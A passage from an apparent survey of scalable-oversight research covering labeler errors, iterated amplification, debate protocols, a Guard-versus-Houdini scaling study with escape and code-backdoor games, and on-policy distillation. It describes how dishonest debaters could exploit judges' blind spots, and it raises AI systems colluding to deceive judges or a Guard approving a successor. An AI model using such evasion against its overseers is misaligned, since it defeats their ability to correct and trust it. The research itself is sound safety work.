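3. It uses this sample to train a *difference classifier*, which predicts where the weak labeler will differ from the strong one.
4. For the remaining disputed examples, it asks the strong labeler where it predicts a difference and the weak labeler elsewhere.

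If the difference classifier predicts a difference that isn't there, it only wastes a strong label. Missing a real difference puts a wrong label into the training data, and because these errors recur in the same places, more data doesn't average them out. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore strictly limit missed differences and minimise the number of strong labels within that limit.

How many strong labels the learner saves depends on where the weak labeler errs. As learning proceeds, the disputed examples get closer to the decision boundary. The learner keeps saving strong labels if the weak labeler is reliable for a good share of these examples. If the weak labeler is mostly wrong there, the difference classifier ends up predicting every time that the weak and strong labels differ, and the later rounds need about as many strong labels as they would without a weak labeler. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm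 for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removes the assumption that some available difference classifier predicts the differences perfectly. Its method doesn't require the weak labeler's accuracy in advance, but it still requires a strong labeler.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies a similar division of labour to language models. A reward model scores most pairs of outputs, and a stronger model judges the pairs the reward model is uncertain about. This is simpler than training a difference classifier, but it misses cases where the reward model is confident and wrong. A difference classifier can learn to recognise those cases because it trains on examples that both labelers have judged.

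### Errors outside these models

Yan and colleagues assume that at every point the labeler is wrong at most half the time. This assumption fails if a reviewer consistently underrates one kind of flaw. Suppose that $x$ measures the severity of an output's worst flaw, and that outputs above 0.5 should fail, but the reviewer passes everything up to 0.6. Binary search then finds a threshold of 0.6 within ten questions, and every answer is consistent with it. Repeating the questions gives the same result. If the reviewer hesitates over outputs near 0.6, the abstentions also indicate the wrong threshold.

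The other two analyses don't avoid the problem. Zhu and Nowak measure error against the labels' own probabilities, so a label that is wrong 80% of the time counts as the right answer. Zhang and Chaudhuri allow the weak labeler to be wrong anywhere, but only because they treat the strong labeler's labels as the truth.

Asking more people helps if their errors are independent and each person is right more than half the time. If five labelers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, no better than one labeler. On questions that each labeler gets wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote with independent errors is wrong about 68% of the time.

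In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) study a crowd in which some fraction of the labelers are perfect and the rest may answer arbitrarily and even collude. If clearly more than half are perfect, the learner can succeed without a trusted expert, using a constant number of labels per example on average. If only 40% are perfect, the others could outvote them, but the learner can still succeed with one answer from a trusted expert. For a smaller perfect fraction $p$, it needs at most $2/p$ such answers. A few expert answers can therefore be enough, provided that some labelers already know the truth and the learner only has to identify them.

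This no longer works if nobody in the crowd is perfect. Awasthi and colleagues can still separate good labelers from bad ones when at least half are good, but learning an accurate classifier from them becomes much harder. They point out that all the labelers might follow the same slightly wrong rule, in which case they would never disagree and comparing their labels would not expose the error. Overseers with the same training, or model judges built on the same base model, could plausibly come close to this on outputs beyond their skill.

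### Questions that people can answer

A learner can also take the labeler's abilities into account when it chooses its questions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that learns a person's preferences by showing two movements and asking which is better. Suppose that the person's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, and that they prefer whichever speed is closer to it. A robot designed only to rule out half the possibilities may ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. The answer would split the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. Asking about 2 and 8 would split the range at the same point, and most people could answer.

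A popular selection rule at the time, *volume removal*, doesn't distinguish these questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical movements. They replace it with *information gain*, which for a question $Q$ with answer $q$ is

$$H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,H(q \mid \omega, Q),$$

where $\omega$ stands for the person's true preferences and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences, so it measures how hard the person finds the choice. Suppose the robot considers both answers equally likely, which makes the first term 1 bit. If the person would always choose the option that fits their preferences, the question yields the full bit. If they would do so 90% of the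 time, it yields 0.53 bits, and at 75% only 0.19. Two identical movements yield nothing.

In simulations of four robot tasks with 100 randomly drawn sets of preferences, information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers than volume removal. Allowing the reply "about equal" reduced wrong answers further. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules on people, 15 with two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also compared the final results and preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), stresses that the preference for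 easy questions follows from trying to learn as much as possible, not from courtesy to the user.

The method assumes that people make mistakes mainly when two options are almost equally good. This is reasonable for personal preferences, on which the person is the authority, but less so for factual judgements. If an overseer confidently prefers the worse of two answers, the method treats this as a clear preference, and the learner may keep selecting such questions because they seem easy.

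Researchers disagree about which pairs of language model outputs to compare. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, arguing that the most ambiguous pairs are the most informative. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labeled data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random choice with a rule based on model uncertainty and reward gaps under equal budgets, and found random choice hard to beat. Near-ties are a good choice only if the labeler can tell the two outputs apart.

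The formula for information gain also implies that an overseer's answers become less informative as the policy overtakes the overseer. The policy can increasingly predict the answers to easy questions, and the overseer is also unsure about the questions that remain open. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the learner should stop asking once even the best question yields too little information to justify the burden of asking it, and a capable policy could reach that point with much still to learn. In their robot tasks, easy questions were enough because the person's preferences were a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, so the weights learned from clear-cut comparisons also settled the close ones. No such formula connects the proofs an overseer can check to those it can't, so experiments are needed to find out whether labels on easy tasks carry over to hard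 ones.

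## Arguments that a weaker overseer can keep up

People can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced. If this holds for most of the work that AI systems do, a policy can become somewhat better than its overseer before the overseer's judgements fail. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is based on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

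### Checking and producing

The Hamiltonian cycle problem asks for a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With known methods, finding one can take exponential time in the worst case, but anyone can check a given route by following it and ticking off the points. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form the class NP, and problems that a computer can solve quickly form the class P. Computer scientists widely believe that the two classes differ, and Leike and colleagues take this as support for their assumption. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gives the more practical example of a software bug, which is much easier to confirm once a model has pointed it out than to find.

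John Wentworth objects, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that by definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The comparison therefore shows only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops.

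An overseer can handle this example by accepting only programs that come with a good reason to believe they stop, such as a loop that counts down from ten. Leike and colleagues take a similar approach to yes-or-no questions, whose answers are trivial to produce but may be hard to check. They expect that if the policy must also explain its answer, the explanation will be easier to check than to write. The drawback is that the overseer has to reject correct outputs for which nobody can give a checkable explanation.

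Checking is less reliable when approving an output means claiming that it has no flaw. A valid route proves that a network has a round trip visiting every point exactly once, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove in general that a network has none. Similarly, a reviewer who finds no weakness in a piece of software has not shown that it cannot be hacked. The reviewer may have missed a weakness, and finding it can take as much skill as writing secure code. Joe Carlsmith also argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that conceptual research is harder to evaluate than empirical research, because reviewers can do little except think about it.

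Even where checking an output is easier than producing it, a policy that keeps improving will eventually produce outputs that an overseer who doesn't improve can't reliably judge. The main proposals for scalable oversight therefore use the policy's own growing ability to help the overseer.

### Overseers assisted by earlier policies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes *iterated amplification*, in which a person working with several copies of the policy trains the next version.

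1. The person receives a question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current policy answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The policy trains to predict the combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
4. The improved policy answers the subquestions in the next round.

At first the policy's answers are random, and the person does all the work. Once the policy learns to answer simple questions, the person can use its answers to answer slightly harder ones. To judge a transit plan, for example, the person could have some copies of the policy estimate the costs and others work out which groups the system would serve badly, then weigh the results. The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. The advantage can be small, because the policy can still learn from a team that is only 10% better.

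Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the policy had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. The decomposition halves the problem by treating 40 repetitions, for example, as 20 repetitions done twice. The policy learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers. A short program stood in for the person, and the policy needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to it per task, compared with tens of millions of labelled examples for ordinary training. Training can remain stable without correct answers supplied from outside, at least on tasks that split cleanly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can break down real work in this way.

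Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which developers first train models on narrow evaluation tasks and then use them to help the user judge a more capable policy. If the policy writes novels, one helper might summarise the plot and another might assess how the characters develop. Each helper's task has to be simpler than the task it helps to evaluate, so that the chain of helpers ends in tasks the user can judge alone.

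The evaluation also has to cover every aspect that matters. If no helper checks whether the plot is consistent, training won't reward the next policy for making it consistent. Leike and colleagues suggest training another model to identify what an evaluation plan omits.

They leave open whether errors accumulate along the chain. If an answer is right only when two subanswers are right, and errors are independent, a 1% error rate at the bottom grows to more than 25% after five levels. Christiano and colleagues' policy did become slightly less accurate from one level to the next, but it still learned the tasks. Leike and colleagues hope that combining several models, or training models to look for mistakes, would reduce errors instead of passing them on.

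### Debate

In debate, an opponent searches for the flaws in a model's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and one model's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on a claim that they regard as empirical, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

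The theoretical argument replaces the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With more turns, the judge can settle a wider range of questions.

| What the judge does with question $q$ | Condition for a "yes" | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it alone | $H(q)$ | P |
| Checks one proposed solution $x$ | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
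| Hears a solution $x$ and an objection $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Hears a polynomial number of alternating turns | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

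For example, suppose Alice, the first debater, states how many primes there are below $2^{40}$ (about a trillion). She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, so Bob, the second debater, names a wrong half and Alice splits it again. After 40 rounds, only one number is left. The judge has done 40 subtractions and now only has to check whether that number is prime, without counting the primes.

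An ideal judge also needs to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that if a circuit with $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of the transcript, which is 33 bits for a billion gates.

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the designer can choose a judge who applies the right rule without error. Irving and colleagues point out that people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so a true rebuttal may fail to persuade. They also worry that people may be unable to follow debates about concepts they don't know, or to combine many pieces of weak evidence correctly. They hope there is a threshold of judging skill above which the debaters' ability is the only limit, and that people are above it or can reach it with training. Later researchers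 have tested debate on people and used it to train models.

### Arguments that are too costly to refute

The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can make an *obfuscated argument*, one with a flaw that neither side can locate.

Suppose $x$ is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that $x$ is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that the claim is false. Alice nevertheless divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To continue the debate, Bob has to name a range that does. Narrowing this down is equivalent to factoring $x$, which is hard enough that common encryption methods rely on it, so Bob loses even though he knows that the argument is wrong somewhere.

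One solution is to require a complete argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. But the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that careful people could in principle check from beginning to end. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting why every part works.

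Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid this requirement by changing Bob's task.

1. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the steps repeat until a person can judge what remains.

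Alice scores by correctly predicting whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low compared with the next round's estimates or, at the end, the human judgement. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and after another split of the same kind the error is about one percentage point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

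Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot exploit on average, using not too much more computation than Alice. But the computation the proof allows Bob grows with $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims, so each claim has to be split into only a few.

An honest Alice can also lose, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest win only for *stable* arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Suppose that a claim counts as true if most of 99 published studies support it. If 66 do, 17 of them would have to be mistaken to reverse the result, and $\rho$ is about 4. If only 50 do, a single mistake is enough,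 and $\rho$ is 50. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. An earlier version of their paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as authors.

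*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol. Alice marks each subclaim as true or false, and Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim at random to contest. In the example with 66 supporting studies, if the conclusion is false, Alice must have marked at least 17 of the 66 wrongly, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. If each subclaim breaks down in the same way over five levels, the chance of reaching a false statement at the bottom is at least $1/4^5$, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 repetitions then expose a false claim with 95% probability, even though the full argument would contain $99^5$, or nearly ten billion, final statements.

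Li and colleagues' guarantee applies to every individual claim, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee against false claims applies only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people questions without using any knowledge of how they reach their answers. A substantially better protocol would therefore have to use facts about how people make judgements.

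### A judge with blind spots

In these theorems, the human judge's answers define what is correct. If the judge is consistently wrong about the last statement in a debate, the wrong side wins every time.

A judge with a low average error rate can still decide many debates wrongly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes the questions people normally encounter from those that trained debaters put to them. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions. If dishonest debaters learn to end half of their debates on questions from that 1%, the judge decides half of all debates wrongly.

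The same post suggests letting Bob overrule the judge, as long as the questions he overrules make up at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary questions. If Alice steers the debate into one of the judge's blind spots, Bob can cancel the verdict there. Alice then wins only with arguments that would survive any set of errors of that size. But a dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true claim. A commenter gives the example of a debate about whether one particular program stops. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions, so Bob might be allowed to overrule every one of them.

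Commenters also ask how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without trusted answers. One reply is to give some questions to teams with more time and expertise and compare the results. Another is to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. The second method bases the safety margin on the system's usefulness, which may have little to do with how often judges are wrong.

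Bowkis and colleagues argue that systematic error is pervasive in AI safety research. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts can share such errors for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could wait for better experiments, but reviewers who wrongly declare an AI system safe may discover their mistake only after its release.

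Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because of the unfamiliar mistakes, unverifiable arguments and selection for approval described in the first section. They add that AI agents can produce far more work than people can review carefully, and that their errors may be correlated because they share training data and parameters. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

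The usual reply is that overseers can break a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, even if the parts still require judgement. They consider it an open question whether safety research can be broken down this way. Somebody must then combine the parts, and they think existing protocols don't handle correlated errors satisfactorily.

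Stability gives some protection here because its definition allows errors to coincide in any pattern. With $\rho = 4$ and at most a 5% chance of error in each study, the majority conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. This guarantee is weak, and it depends on the 5% limit being correct and a majority of studies being the right standard. A shared blind spot could easily raise the chance of error above 5%.

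Carlsmith instead argues that AI systems that automate empirical research could do a huge amount of work testing and improving oversight methods. Such tests need gold labels. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and other subjects, with errors that experts had identified. Researchers can use these to check whether a judge who rejects a solution has found its real flaw.

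A judge's accuracy in debates could fall on harder problems for two reasons. The judge might become less reliable without favouring either side's lies, or arguing for the truth might stop being an advantage. The second is much worse for training, because it would reward debaters for making false claims.

### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

None of these arguments predicts how large a capability gap an overseer can tolerate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to estimate this by treating oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and a stronger Houdini that tries to get past it. Each player has a rating on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

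$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

A model's rating in a particular game depends on its general skill $g$, which Engels and colleagues also express as an Elo rating. They assume a piecewise-linear relationship:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

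Below a general skill of $g_1$, a model is too weak to play the game. Above $g_2$, extra skill makes no difference, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. In between, each point of general skill adds $\alpha$ points to its rating in the game. Guards and Houdinis have separate lines because a model may be better at one role than the other. Checking is easier than producing if a Guard has a higher rating than a Houdini with the same general skill.

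The model also covers *nested* oversight, in which a trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger AI, which then becomes the next Guard. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 for both roles, Guards rate 400 points higher than equally skilled Houdinis, and the final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard in general skill. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each contest is even and the overall chance is 25%. Four steps give the best result, 33%. But if Guards have no such advantage and the total gap is 400 points, going from one step to two lowers the chance from 9% to 6%. Nesting therefore helps only when Guards already have an advantage in checking.

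Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other and fitted the lines to the results. They measured general skill with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. The last column of the table shows the estimated success rate at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Effect of greater general skill | Guard's success |
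|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify one secret killer among the players by discussion and voting | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

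The standard Elo formula gives a 9% success rate for a single step if a 400-point lead in general skill becomes a 400-point lead in the game. The rates for two of the games are barely higher, and the rate for Mafia is about four points higher. Debate's rate is much higher, but it is only 1.7 points above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The low rate for Wargames probably has little to do with the capability gap, since greater general skill hardly helped the Houdinis there. More likely, the game favours them from the start. Engels and colleagues estimate that success rates fall further against stronger systems.

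The games leave out much of what makes real oversight hard. The Houdinis were prompted to deceive but not trained against the Guards, so there was no selection for errors that a particular Guard misses. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, whereas a real attack could be spread over several files. The debaters always opposed each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

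The calculation for nested oversight also treats the steps as independent. A Guard that should have failed an earlier check might deliberately approve the next model, so one failure could undermine every later step. The fitted lines come from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far weaker than current ones, and the estimates assume that the lines stay straight beyond the data. The Guards were all language models, so the results don't measure how well people would do as Guards.

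## Tests of teachers on text written by another model

In *on-policy distillation*, a *student* model writes an answer and a *teacher* model scores each word given the text before it. The method resembles DAgger, with the student as the policy and the teacher as the expert. DAgger's guarantee does not cover how reliable the expert is. When the expert is a model, researchers can measure its reliability by cutting the student's text at some point, having the teacher continue it many times, and counting how often the teacher reaches the right answer.

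In most of these tests the teacher is the more capable model, so a policy that has overtaken its overseer can't explain the failures.

### The recoverability gap

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A common score for the student's token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the student's text up to that point, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the token. If the teacher gives it 60% and the student 20%, the score is +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 5%, the score is −1.4, and training makes it less likely. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, list Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and NVIDIA among the companies that use this form of training.

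Such scores are a good guide only if the teacher's preferences lead to a right answer from the point the student has reached. The *recoverability gap* measures this by subtracting the teacher's accuracy when it continues the student's text from its accuracy when it starts from scratch. In *Less is More*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a teacher from Alibaba's Qwen family. The teacher solved 65.3% of the problems alone, 62.7% after 100 tokens of the student's text and 51.75% after 300, so the gap grew from 2.6 percentage points to about 13.5. The student alone solved 51%, which means that 300 tokens of its text removed nearly all of the teacher's lead.

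Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O2PD*, ran a cross-prefix test in which a student model and a teacher model continued each other's text on the same problems. Working alone, the student solved 73.8% of the problems and the teacher 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as it was given more of the student's text, and the student's accuracy rose as it was given more of the teacher's.

Part of this fall is unavoidable, because once the student's text is complete, the teacher has nothing left to add and its accuracy must equal the student's 73.8%. This would be true even if the student's text were perfectly familiar to the teacher. A fall is informative only if it comes early, as it did for Zhou and colleagues, whose training answers averaged about 1,000 tokens.

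The fall in accuracy also came early in another test. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged a teacher's accuracy over five mathematics competitions. The teacher scored 61% when it started from scratch, 33% when it continued from the first quarter of the student's text, 29% from half and 22% from nine tenths. The student scored 12% on its own. They acknowledge that they didn't have the teacher continue its own text for comparison, so the length of the text might explain the fall. But they also point out that a model continuing its own text is just producing another of its ordinary answers. By that argument, the teacher would have stayed at about 61% wherever they cut its own text, so the fall must come from something about the student's text, possibly its style or its mistakes.

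### Style or mistakes

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the test that best separates the two. The researchers took 150 correct and 150 incorrect answers from a student, cut each at up to eight points, and had a stronger teacher write 16 continuations from each cut.

| Student's answer | Teacher's accuracy from a blank page | Teacher's accuracy at the last cut |
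|---|---|---|
| Correct | at least 93% | at least 93% |
| Incorrect, on a problem the teacher usually solves | 82% | 29% |
| Incorrect, on a problem the teacher usually fails | 14% | 5% |

Another model also wrote the correct answers, and they did not hurt the teacher's performance, so unfamiliar style alone seems to matter little, although correct answers may also be closer to what the teacher would have written. The teacher failed in the bottom row because it could seldom solve those problems anyway. In the middle row, it increasingly adopted the student's mistakes. The share of its continuations that ended in the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% at first to 35% by the last cut, which was half of all its failures.

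A model can be misled in this way by text in its own style. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found the same pattern in *self-distillation*, where the teacher is a copy of the student with a correct solution in its prompt. The teacher's accuracy fell over the course of incorrect student answers, and held steady or rose over the course of correct ones. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted each of 15 models with a passage it had written about a different problem. On mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, average accuracy dropped to 74.9%. A model's accuracy when starting from scratch is evidently a poor guide to its reliability on disturbed text, since the model with the best ordinary benchmark score recovered only 33.4% of the time, while one of the smallest recovered 98.4%.

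*Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test that replaced a growing share of a correct solution with random tokens. The teacher had the full solution in its prompt and had to predict the solution's next token. Its accuracy fell steadily from 80.4% with no corruption to 3.8% when every preceding token was random. Bad context can thus keep a model from using a solution in its own prompt, though students' mistakes don't look like random tokens.

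On real student text the figure was 6.5%, which is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues point out that once the student's wording departs from the reference solution, the next token of the reference is often no longer a sensible continuation. A good correction from the teacher would then still count as a miss.

Mistakes also matter more than length when a student acts over many turns. In *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart*, Gui, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated customer-service tasks, the average probability the teacher gave to the student's tokens hardly changed over the first 13 turns. In failed tasks, it dropped by a modest 0.3 standard deviations at the student's first wrong action. Part of that drop is desirable, because a good teacher should give a wrong action a low probability.

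### Text from a stronger model

Most tests so far have a strong teacher judge a weaker model's text. An overseer of a more capable policy has to judge a stronger model's text, and the closest experiment to that is in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, July 2026). In prefix replay, the history up to some step comes from a recording of the teacher's work. The student writes only the next step, and the teacher scores it.

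Liao and colleagues justify this with a bound on how far the training loss can be from an ideal one, in which perfect guidance replaces the teacher's:

$$|\text{ideal} - \text{actual}| \le \sum_t \Big( 2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t, \rho_t) + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[\epsilon_t] \Big).$$

Here $d_t$ is the distribution of histories that the student would produce by step $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the distribution it trains on. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the distance between the two, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\epsilon_t$ is the error from using the teacher's preferences instead of ideal ones. Training on the student's own histories (on-policy data) makes the distance zero but may increase the teacher's error, so it isn't always the best choice. Suppose $B = 1$ and the teacher's error is 0.30 on the student's histories and 0.05 on the teacher's own histories. Training on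 the teacher's histories then gives a smaller bound only if their distance from the student's is below 0.125.

Liao and colleagues tested the role of the teacher's reliability by using the same 8-billion-parameter teacher for all scoring and varying only which model produced the histories. The student did best with histories from the teacher itself and worse with those from larger or stronger models, even though stronger models make fewer mistakes. The researchers conclude that a teacher's scores are trustworthy only on histories that it might have produced.

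The result is striking because it can't come from the teacher adopting a weak student's mistakes. But the experiment measured the accuracy of the trained student, not of the teacher, and stronger text could lower the student's accuracy in several ways:

- The text may be unfamiliar to the teacher and make its scores less accurate, as Liao and colleagues believe.
- It may take an approach that the teacher isn't able to complete, which would be incapacity.
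- It may be so unlike the student's work that the student practises in situations it will never reach. This would increase the distance in the bound even if the teacher's scores were perfect.
- The stronger model may already have done the hard part, so that the student has little left to learn.

Other experiments suggest that unfamiliarity alone does not make a stronger model's text harmful. In the cross-prefix test, the student did better when it received more of the teacher's text. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a stronger model's verified solution. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, completed 71.0% of these solutions correctly, and one with 4 billion completed 91.9%.

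Models usually fail to complete a stronger model's correct reasoning on problems they can rarely solve themselves. Li and Goyal chose mathematics problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and gave it the opening of a stronger model's correct reasoning. On the problems that all the tested models found this hard, none succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. Openings written by the model whose outputs they had trained on were no more useful, so familiarity with the style didn't make up for the missing ability.

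The prefix-replay result shows that better text can make a fixed teacher less useful, but it covers only one pairing on mathematics tasks and doesn't show why this happens. Measuring the teacher's own accuracy on each generator's histories would help considerably to explain the effect.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop the student's answer early. Zhou and colleagues had the student write only its first 100 tokens, or 50 in one case. On MATH-500 this beat full-length training for all nine pairs of models in their main comparison, and a training step took 8 seconds instead of 194. When training instead updated all of the student's parameters, stopping early did worse for one of two pairs, scoring 56.2% against 58.2%. Wang and colleagues also found that it did worse than full-length self-distillation for two of three model sizes. They got better results by stopping early only on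 incorrect answers, because the later parts of correct answers still held useful guidance.

Early stopping may work partly because later scores are redundant. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, disagreement between student and teacher on the later, unscored tokens also fell by 30–40%, presumably because the opening of a solution determines the approach.

Developers can also choose the cut-off separately for each text. Liu and colleagues stop scoring where the teacher favours its top candidate token less strongly over the second, considering only tokens that the student was likely to write. This raised a small student's average over five benchmarks from 36.8% to 40.1%, and random cut-offs did worse. Gui and colleagues end an attempt once the teacher has given the student's tokens too little probability in total, and matched the results of full-length training 3.7 times as fast.

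Neither signal would be safe with a policy more capable than its teacher. A teacher can strongly prefer the wrong token, and it gives a low probability to mistakes and also to excellent steps it would never have produced. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) avoids this by using the teacher's scores only if the teacher can reach the correct answer from the student's text. This requires an answer key and leaves out problems that are too hard for the teacher.

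Prefix replay, which starts from the teacher's own text, had mixed results. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher | Student before distillation | Student trained on its own histories | Student trained on the teacher's histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 55.5% | Qwen3-4B, 45.0% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
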